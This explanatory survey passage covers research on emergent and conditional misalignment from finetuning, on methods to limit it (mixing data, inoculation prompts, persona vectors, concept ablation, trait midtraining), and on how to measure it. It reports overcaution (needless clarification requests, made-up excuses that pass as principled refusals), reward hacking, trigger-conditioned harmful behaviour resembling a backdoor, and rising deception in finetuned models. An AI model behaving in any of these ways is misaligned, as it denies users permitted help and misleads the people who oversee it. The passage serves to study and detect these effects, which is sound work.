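Mixing and inoculation can work against each other. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of reward hacking in small, harmless tasks, with system text saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. When that text was present, at most 6.7% of the finetuned model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, little more than the original model's 4.3%.

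They then replaced four-fifths of these examples with the original model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Although the model was trained on only a fifth as many bad examples, its misalignment rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary assistant prompt.

Clarke and colleagues call this homeopathic learning, and they found it in very different settings. In one, a teacher model told to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The same model wrote the clean examples, which were lists for other users, without that instruction. In another, requests from Michael received archaic bird names and requests from other users received modern ones. They also trained a small image network on digits with a white patch in one corner, all mislabelled as 7, and tested it on digits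 that had never appeared with the patch in training.

| Behaviour when the cue is present | Bad examples only | With clean, contrasting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers (inoculation prompt) | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Answers in German ("Michael") | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers with a 19th-century outlook ("Michael") | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Digits read as 7 (white patch) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The judge of the bird-name answers was lenient, but that can't explain the difference between Michael and other names. Longer training doesn't explain the effect either. When the researchers trained on the German teacher's lists alone for as many updates as on the largest mixture, the model still never answered in German. Removing the names from the prompts also brought the rate to zero in all nine versions they tried.

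The good examples have to resemble the bad ones. When common public datasets replaced the honest answers in the reward-hacking mixture, the misalignment rate was between 6.0% and 9.7%.

### Which cue gets the credit

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Each bad example contains two cues, the task (continuing a list of numbers, say) and the trigger (the name Michael). Let *t* be the credit training gives the task and *g* the credit it gives the trigger. On a bad example, the model predicts *t* + *g* of the trait, and the true amount is 1. On a good example, which has only the task, it predicts *t*, and the true amount is 0.

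Training also penalises changes from the original model. The task shapes the whole prompt and response, so a small change of weights is enough to link it to the trait. A name is a faint cue and needs a larger change. With 100 bad examples, *n* good ones and invented penalties of 1 and 20, training minimises

100 × (1 − *t* − *g*)² + *n* × *t*² + 1 × *t*² + 20 × *g*²

Without good examples, the fit depends only on the sum of *t* and *g*, and the penalties determine how that sum is divided. The task gets twenty times as much credit as the trigger because crediting the task is penalized less. A good example separates the two cues because it has the task without the trait, and the more such examples there are, the more crediting the task worsens the fit.

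| Good examples | Credit to the task | Credit to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 on an unrelated task | 0.94 | 0.05 |

If someone named Michael asks for a short story, the prompt contains the trigger but not the task, so only the right-hand column matters. The model trained on bad examples alone shows almost none of the trait, because it has linked the trait to lists of numbers. Every row uses the same bad examples, but the model also trained on 1,000 good examples shows most of the trait.

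Measurements of the German students' activations fit this account. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which the model's activations move when system text includes a request for German. Training on bad examples alone moved the activations slightly in that direction for every name, by 100 units for Michael and 51 for others. Training on a mixture shifted them by 600 units for Michael, while the shift for other names was almost perpendicular to the German direction.

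The regression doesn't account for all the results. It predicts that bad examples alone never transmit the trait, yet 50,000 of them did so in another model, Gemma-3-4b. It also doesn't explain why the effect disappeared in the number experiment when the researchers switched from AdamW to plain gradient descent. The risky financial advice didn't show the effect either, because those examples caused misalignment on their own. The account explains how credit can move from one cue to another, but developers can't use it to determine a safe ratio of good to bad examples.

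It does suggest caution about any feature that only the bad examples share, such as an inoculation prompt added only to them or a template used by a single data supplier. Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising such features before combining data from several sources, though they have not tested this.

### Acting on the activations

Two methods from 2025 change the model's activations during finetuning without changing the data. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* finds a direction for a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, by comparing the model's average activations when system text asks for the trait and when it asks for the opposite. The researchers add this vector to the activations throughout finetuning and remove it afterwards. Much like an inoculation prompt, the vector already supplies the trait, so training is less likely to build it into the weights.

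In tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, this limited the growth of evil, sycophancy and invented facts, with little loss on a test of general knowledge. Subtracting the vector from an already finetuned model also reduced the traits, but harmed general ability more. The developer has to name the trait, choose the strength of the vector and have access to the model's internals. Kaczér and colleagues also tried an evil vector, but found well-chosen good examples more effective.

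Concept ablation finetuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed, removes a direction instead of adding one. At chosen layers, it replaces the activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

where *v* is a direction of length 1 that stands for an unwanted concept. If *h* has a component of 3 along *v*, *h*′ has a component of 0. Training can't lower the loss by using that direction, so it has to find another way to fit the examples. To choose the directions, the researchers look for ones that matter in finetuning, read the texts that activate each one most, and pick out those that seem related to misalignment.

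Removing these directions made models finetuned on insecure code give about a tenth as many misaligned answers, and they still learned to write the code. The method needs no new data, but someone has to interpret the directions correctly. Removing too much can also keep the model from learning what it was meant to learn, as happened when Nadaf removed a whole persona subspace.

### Making wanted traits spread

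Sometimes a developer wants a change to spread. Nobody can write a sample response for every situation in which a model should be honest, so a few thousand examples have to teach behavior that carries over to other situations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a stage between pretraining and finetuning, called midtraining, in which the model trains on documents that discuss its intended character and the reasons for it. Two models could then adopt different values after identical finetuning, depending on the documents. If finetuning picks out a character, as in the persona selection model, the documents may change which character best fits the examples.

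Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted this method for Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. From a short list of positive traits, the team generated documents describing how Gemini has them. It also generated sample chats, mostly about difficult personal advice, in which a model with the traits in its system prompt answered a single message. The team had these answers criticised and rewritten, then deleted the system prompt before training. This is the reverse of inoculation, because no instruction in the prompt accounts for the behaviour and the model has to learn it as its default.

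The team tested the finetuned model in situations unlike the training chats. In one test, a user with delusions pressed the model over many messages to agree. In another, an automated auditor adapted its pressure over five turns. In agentic tests, the model had tools and faced either a conflict between ethics and performance or a threat to its own autonomy. The chat finetuning made the traits hold in these situations too.

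The documents taught the model to state the traits better than the chats did, but they were harder to use. The first models trained on them could list good principles without following them in conversation, and the team spent weeks on midtraining runs that damaged other abilities. The team thinks starting from the base model helped, because midtraining an already finetuned model can erase its chat skills. Most of its advice on midtraining comes from experience rather than controlled comparisons.

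Mixing the trait chats with Gemini's ordinary finetuning data made the model much less likely to behave strangely than training on the trait chats alone after the ordinary finetuning. The chats contained no tool calls, and some models became worse at using tools. Such a model may make up an excuse for not using a tool, which can pass for a principled refusal in a safety test.

A pattern can also spread when every example of it is reasonable. To teach "appropriate agency", the team wrote chats in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests. The finetuned model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" The obvious correction is to add near-miss prompts, which are clear questions with direct answers. The team built a program that searches a whole dataset for overused patterns.

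Some of the training chats opened with sympathy for the user's feelings, which the team suspected of encouraging delusions. Removing those chats lowered the share of the model's answers that opened this way from 26% to 20%, but did not change how often the model confirmed a delusion. The habit had spread to the model without affecting its safety score, so the team's guess about the cause was wrong.

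### The methods compared

The methods can be combined with each other, and any of them can be used with penalties on distance from the starting model. Most of the experiments summarised below are small, so effect sizes may differ for other models or datasets.

| Method | What it reduces | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in good examples | Misalignment on ordinary questions | Misalignment on prompts that resemble the bad examples, which contrasting data can strengthen | More data and a longer run |
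| Later finetuning on good examples | Misalignment on ordinary questions and, in GPT-4o, most of the conditional kind | A small remainder, or a large one on tasks the good examples don't cover | A second run, and perhaps some of the skill from the first |
| Inoculation prompts | The described behaviour, when the prompt doesn't ask for it | The behaviour under the same instruction, and sometimes under similar, opposite or unrelated ones | Knowing the behaviour in advance, trying several wordings, and sometimes more compliance with harmful requests |
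| Own responses or reasoning traces, with inoculation | Part of the conditional misalignment | Misalignment under the exact training instruction | Generating and filtering new responses, with uneven results across models |
| Adding a persona vector during training | Growth of the chosen trait | Traits for which nobody has made a vector | Access to activations, and tuning the strength |
| Concept ablation finetuning | Misaligned answers, about tenfold on insecure code | Effects that use directions nobody picked out | Interpreting directions, and a risk of blocking the intended lesson |
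| Trait documents and sample chats | Unwanted behaviour in situations the chats don't cover | Habits of style that the chats overuse | A large, carefully revised dataset, and lost abilities if ordinary data is missing |

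## Testing a finetuned model for unintended changes

No method of limiting unintended changes works every time, so the developer has to test the finished model. The developer can sensibly start with prompts close to the training data, move to less similar ones, and then return to prompts that share the training data's format and topic, because ordinary questions alone can miss conditional misalignment.

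### Five tests, in order

The table applies the procedure to the model that should admit when it doesn't know a fact.

| Test | Example prompts | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour on unseen prompts | Held-out questions the base model can't answer | It invents an answer |
| Near misses | Questions it can answer, and questions about characters in well-known novels | It claims ignorance |
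| Old skills and refusals | Maths, code, precise instructions, harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful | Scores fall, or refusals rise or fall |
| Unrelated open questions | "I feel bored", or a question about ruling the world | Hostile or strange answers |
| Unrelated questions in the format or topic of the training data | The same open questions, set in an obscure village or worded like a quiz | Answers worse than those to the plain versions |

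Testing starts with the trained behaviour because, if the model has not learned it from the examples, good behaviour elsewhere is little evidence about the side effects of learning it.

A finetuned model can fail on near misses in two ways, which *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) calls overflowing and sticking. A model finetuned to answer "Is this a cyber attack?" overflowed into neighbouring subjects, flagging chemical harms and misinformation too. Sticking occurred when the model got a new question about similar text, such as whether the user was French. It kept saying yes to the kinds of harm it had seen in training, although it would have answered correctly before finetuning. Near misses should therefore include new subjects under the old instruction and old subjects under a new one.

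Standard benchmarks cover most old skills, but refusals need testing with both harmful and safe prompts. XSTest, for example, has 250 safe prompts for detecting excessive refusal. Refusal tests can't replace open-ended questions, though. In *An Emergent Mirage*, models that gave misaligned answers to harmless questions showed no strong signal on StrongREJECT, a common set of harmful requests.

For the last test, the developer lists features the training examples share, such as layout, subject, system text or recurring names, and adds each one to the open questions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) repeated the poisoned-fish experiment on Qwen3-14B, and the model gave harmful advice when a prompt mentioned the sea.

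Questions in the format of the training data can also greatly reduce the sampling needed to find a problem. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 20% of questions in that format and to 0.4% of plain ones. Ten independent answers to questions in the training format would all look fine only 11% of the time, while a hundred answers to plain questions would all look fine 67% of the time.

### The starting model and a matched control

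The developer should also run every test on the starting model, with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge. This comparison shows whether finetuning changed anything, but not whether the content of the responses caused the change. To test that, the developer needs a control model finetuned in the same way on the same prompts, but with harmless responses. For the model that admits ignorance, the control's responses could be ordinary attempts at an answer.

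Without a control, a low misalignment rate is hard to interpret. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on unpopular tastes and, separately, on harmless answers with a scatological theme. The misalignment rates were 5.88% and 4.52%. Another group had reported 4.01% after finetuning on insecure code. A developer who found a rate of 5% after training on doubtful data could easily be wrong to blame that data's content, since finetuning on harmless answers can produce a similar rate.

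The control's responses should also match in length. *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026) shows what can happen when they don't. The researchers had 6,000 questions about money with risky answers, and GPT-4o wrote a safe answer to each. They finetuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and repeated the experiment in the reverse order. They tested every 25th checkpoint by sampling 50 answers to each of the eight usual questions.

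The safe answers were initially much longer than the risky ones. With that difference in place, about 40 safe examples were enough to sharply reduce the misalignment rate, and another round of risky answers did not raise it again. Both effects largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths.

The paper doesn't establish why length mattered so much, and its main results come from one model and eight questions. It still gives good reason to compare the average length, layout and vocabulary of two datasets before attributing a difference in results to their meaning.

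### How to compute a misalignment rate

To measure a misalignment rate, researchers ask the model a set of open-ended questions and usually sample its answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. As in the insecure-code study, a judge model scores each answer for alignment and, in a separate request, for coherence. The rate is the share of coherent answers with an alignment score below a threshold, usually 30.

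Gupta and colleagues asked the model trained on unpopular tastes eight questions, 150 times each, for 1,200 answers in all. The judge rated 918 of them coherent, and 54 of those (5.88%) scored below 30 for alignment.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 questions with one answer each, and also excludes clear refusals and unrelated code. One bad answer in 72 is 1.4%, which the paper treats as the noise level. It calls a model dangerous only when more than 6% of its answers are bad, which means at least five bad answers if no answers are excluded.

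The coherence threshold exists because a judge may give garbled text a low alignment score. Nadaf points out that without it, the rate would rise whenever the model became less fluent. But with the threshold, the rate describes only the answers that pass. If finetuning makes a third of the answers incoherent, the rest may not be typical of what the model would otherwise have said, so a report of the rate should include the share of answers discarded.

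### The same answers, different rates

Gupta and colleagues tested how much the misalignment rate depends on the scoring by having different judges score the same answers under two rules. One rule counted an alignment score of exactly 30 as misaligned, and the other did not.

| Finetuning data | Judge and scoring | Exactly 30 not counted | Exactly 30 counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad legal advice | GPT-4o mini, most probable score | 26.87% | 42.00% |
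| Bad legal advice | GPT-4o mini, weighted score | 32.71% | 32.71% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini, most probable score | 3.72% | 9.62% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini, weighted score | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-5 mini, single score | 8.02% | 12.87% |

The boundary matters because judges often give round numbers, and many answers score exactly 30. A weighted score avoids this by averaging the possible scores, each weighted by the probability the judge gives it. Suppose the judge gives 30 a probability of 0.6, 20 a probability of 0.3 and 40 a probability of 0.1. The most probable score is 30, so the answer's classification depends on whether the rule counts 30 as misaligned. The weighted score is 0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 28, which counts as misaligned under both rules.

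Judges still differ after weighting. With the same rule, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini raised the rate for unpopular tastes from 3.72% to 8.02%. The standard judging prompt may also push scores in one direction. Its opening describes the model as one that "might be harmful for humans", and Gupta and colleagues suspect that such wording amplifies a judge's biases, though they did not measure this.

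A rate of 8% in one paper and 4% in another may therefore describe equally misaligned models. Comparisons within a study are safer if the same judge scores every model under rules fixed in advance. A person should also read some of the answers on both sides of the threshold, because even a consistent judge can make systematic errors.

### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

Even a well-measured rate doesn't show which behaviours changed. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues published EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It has 3,202 items from existing benchmarks, about 400 for each behaviour, and a separate scoring guide for each behaviour. A discrimination item, for example, describes two people and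 asks which of them did something, and the right response is that there isn't enough information to tell.

For each finetuned model, the benchmark leaves out prompts on the subject of its training data. For example, a model finetuned on insecure code isn't tested on requests for malware, because bad answers to those requests could be the trained behaviour itself. Two judges from different companies score ten answers to each remaining prompt.

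The benchmark reports a shift for each behaviour:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a behaviour rises from 10% to 28%, the shift is (0.28 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.20. The rate has moved a fifth of the way from 10% to 100%, the worst possible rate. A value of 0 means no change, and a negative value means an improvement.

Dividing by the remaining room makes the same rise count for more when the starting rate is high. A rise from 60% to 78% is also 18 points, but gives a shift of 0.45. This matters most for deception, where the models started at 40% to 70%. Gemma-4-31B's deception rate rose by about 12 points and Llama-3.3-70B's by 24, yet their shifts were close, at 0.425 and 0.446, so the plain rates are worth reading alongside the shifts.

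Domingues and colleagues finetuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause misalignment, producing 104 finetuned models. The table shows results averaged over the datasets. The last two columns show changes in the share of coherent answers and in the average score on science questions, school maths and instruction following.

| Model | Average shift | Deception shift | Discrimination shift | Coherent answers (points) | Skills (points) |
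|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.245 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.207 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.224 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.170 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
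| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Ministral lost more ability than any other model, so some of its large shift may reflect wrong answers caused by that loss. But loss of ability can't explain the results in general. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much and shifted far less, and changes in ability were only weakly related to shifts in behaviours such as hallucination and deception. The controls also shifted by an average of −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the models trained on bad responses.

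### What the usual eight questions miss

The same 104 models also answered the eight questions from the original insecure-code study. The misalignment rate on those questions indicated the overall size of the change fairly well (its rank correlation with the average shift was 0.84), but it was much worse at indicating the kind of change. When two finetuned models had identical rates, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, compared with 0.07 from resampling the test items for a single model.

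Across the eight models, finetuning on insecure code gave an average rate of 0.00 on the usual questions but shifted discrimination by an average of 0.18. A developer who asked only those questions would have missed the shift.

This example is harder to interpret because insecure code was the only dataset without a closely matched control. Its secure-code counterpart shares less than 5% of its prompts. Ministral shifted by 0.275 on average after training on the *secure* code, while no other control in the study exceeded 0.090. Part of the discrimination result could therefore come from training on code of any kind. Training on wrong maths answers, which did have a closely matched control, also produced a score of 0.00 on the usual questions, yet deception shifted by 0.31.

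### A model that hardly changed

Qwen3.8-27B shifted by an average of 0.001, more likely because the adapter barely changed its behaviour than because the model resists emergent misalignment.

Most language models use attention in every layer, but Qwen3.8-27B uses it in only 16 of its 64 layers. The other 48 use a state-space model instead. The adapter covered the feed-forward weights in all 64 layers and the attention weights in the 16, but not the state-space mechanism. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this omission limited what the adapter could do. They found no fault in the training, which had converged.

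The results for the trained behaviour support this suspicion. Two of the datasets directly teach behaviours in the benchmark, hallucination and sycophancy. After training on them, Qwen3.8-27B shifted by 0.000 on hallucination and −0.001 on sycophancy. Leaving out Gemma-4-31B, the other six models shifted by 0.48 to nearly 1 on hallucination and by 0.22 to 0.83 on sycophancy. The check is rough because it uses only 23 hallucination questions and 71 sycophancy questions, all on subjects missing from the training data. But if Qwen3.8-27B didn't learn to hallucinate, we can't use its results to measure how far hallucination training would spread to other behaviours.

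The learning rate is another possible explanation. It was 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate that O'Neill and colleagues recommended for adapters, although the benchmark also scales its adapters up more than usual. Finetuning all the weights, or extending the adapter to the state-space layers, would help distinguish resistance from a failure to learn. The same doubt applies less strongly to Gemma-4-31B, which hardly learned either behaviour (0.010 and 0.053) but did become more deceptive.

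### How far to trust the benchmark

Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the published error ranges cover the choice of test items but not the differences between runs. Some datasets are known to cause side effects in one run and not in another. The ranking as a whole is more reliable than any single entry. Across 15 combinations of thresholds for coherence and misalignment, models in the middle of the ranking sometimes swapped places with a neighbour, but the top two and bottom two kept their positions.

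The judges are a weaker point. One person labelled 425 responses to check them. On the part held out for testing, the two judges' agreement with that person was 0.59 and 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with each other was about 0.80, so they may share some mistakes. For deception, the behaviour that rose most consistently, their agreement with the person was only 0.44 and 0.36. The figures for individual behaviours are imprecise because each rests on about two dozen responses, but human readers still need to confirm the deception results before anyone relies on them.

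All eight models also answered without written reasoning and in single exchanges. The results may not hold for agents or long conversations.

### What a clean result allows someone to say

Suppose a developer asks 100 unrelated questions once each and finds no bad answers. If the true rate of bad answers is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. At a rate of 3%, that is about 0.048, or roughly one in twenty, so at 95% confidence the developer can rule out only rates above about 3%.

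The general shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials with no event. Medical researchers use it for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial in which nobody had a side effect does not show that the drug never causes it, and raises the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out what this means for safety tests. The middle column uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests.

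| True rate of bad answers | Chance that 520 answers are all clean | Answers needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A few hundred prompts are enough to rule out a common problem but nearly useless for detecting a rare one. Comparing two models takes more prompts. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts for each model. If a small test finds no difference between a finetuned model and its control, it may have been too small to detect one.

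These numbers assume independent answers, but repeated answers to one question are correlated. A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and a correlation of 0.1, the 800 answers are equivalent to about 800/10.9, or 73, independent answers. Drawing more answers to the same questions doesn't help much, because at this correlation eight questions can never give the equivalent of more than 80 independent answers. The correction is approximate, but it shows why a new question is usually more informative than another answer to an old one.

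Even a very large test measures a model's behaviour only on the kinds of prompts it contains. Kaur found that the prompts within each of two popular sets of harmful requests were about three times as similar to each other as to real users' queries. A clean result on one kind of prompt doesn't limit the possible rate of bad behaviour on another unless there is reason to think the model behaves similarly on both. This is doubtful for a finetuned model, whose bad behaviour may appear only on prompts that resemble the training data.

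The result also does not transfer to another starting model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code finetuning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. A dataset that passed earlier tests therefore needs testing again when the base model changes.

Before release, a developer with good results could write, for example: "The model learned the intended behaviour. We asked it 300 different questions unrelated to the finetuning, once each, and our judge found no misaligned answers, so the rate on questions like these is probably below 1%. The judge also found none among the answers to another 300 questions written in the format of the training data." The statement should also name the judge and give the thresholds, the number of discarded answers, and the results for the starting model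 and the control.

The developer could not say that the model is safe, that finetuning had no side effects, or that the data contain nothing harmful, because those claims cover untested prompts and behaviours, and failures too rare for the tests to detect. The results also apply only to the tested setup. If the released product adds a new system prompt or lets the model use tools, the developer needs to repeat the tests with that change.
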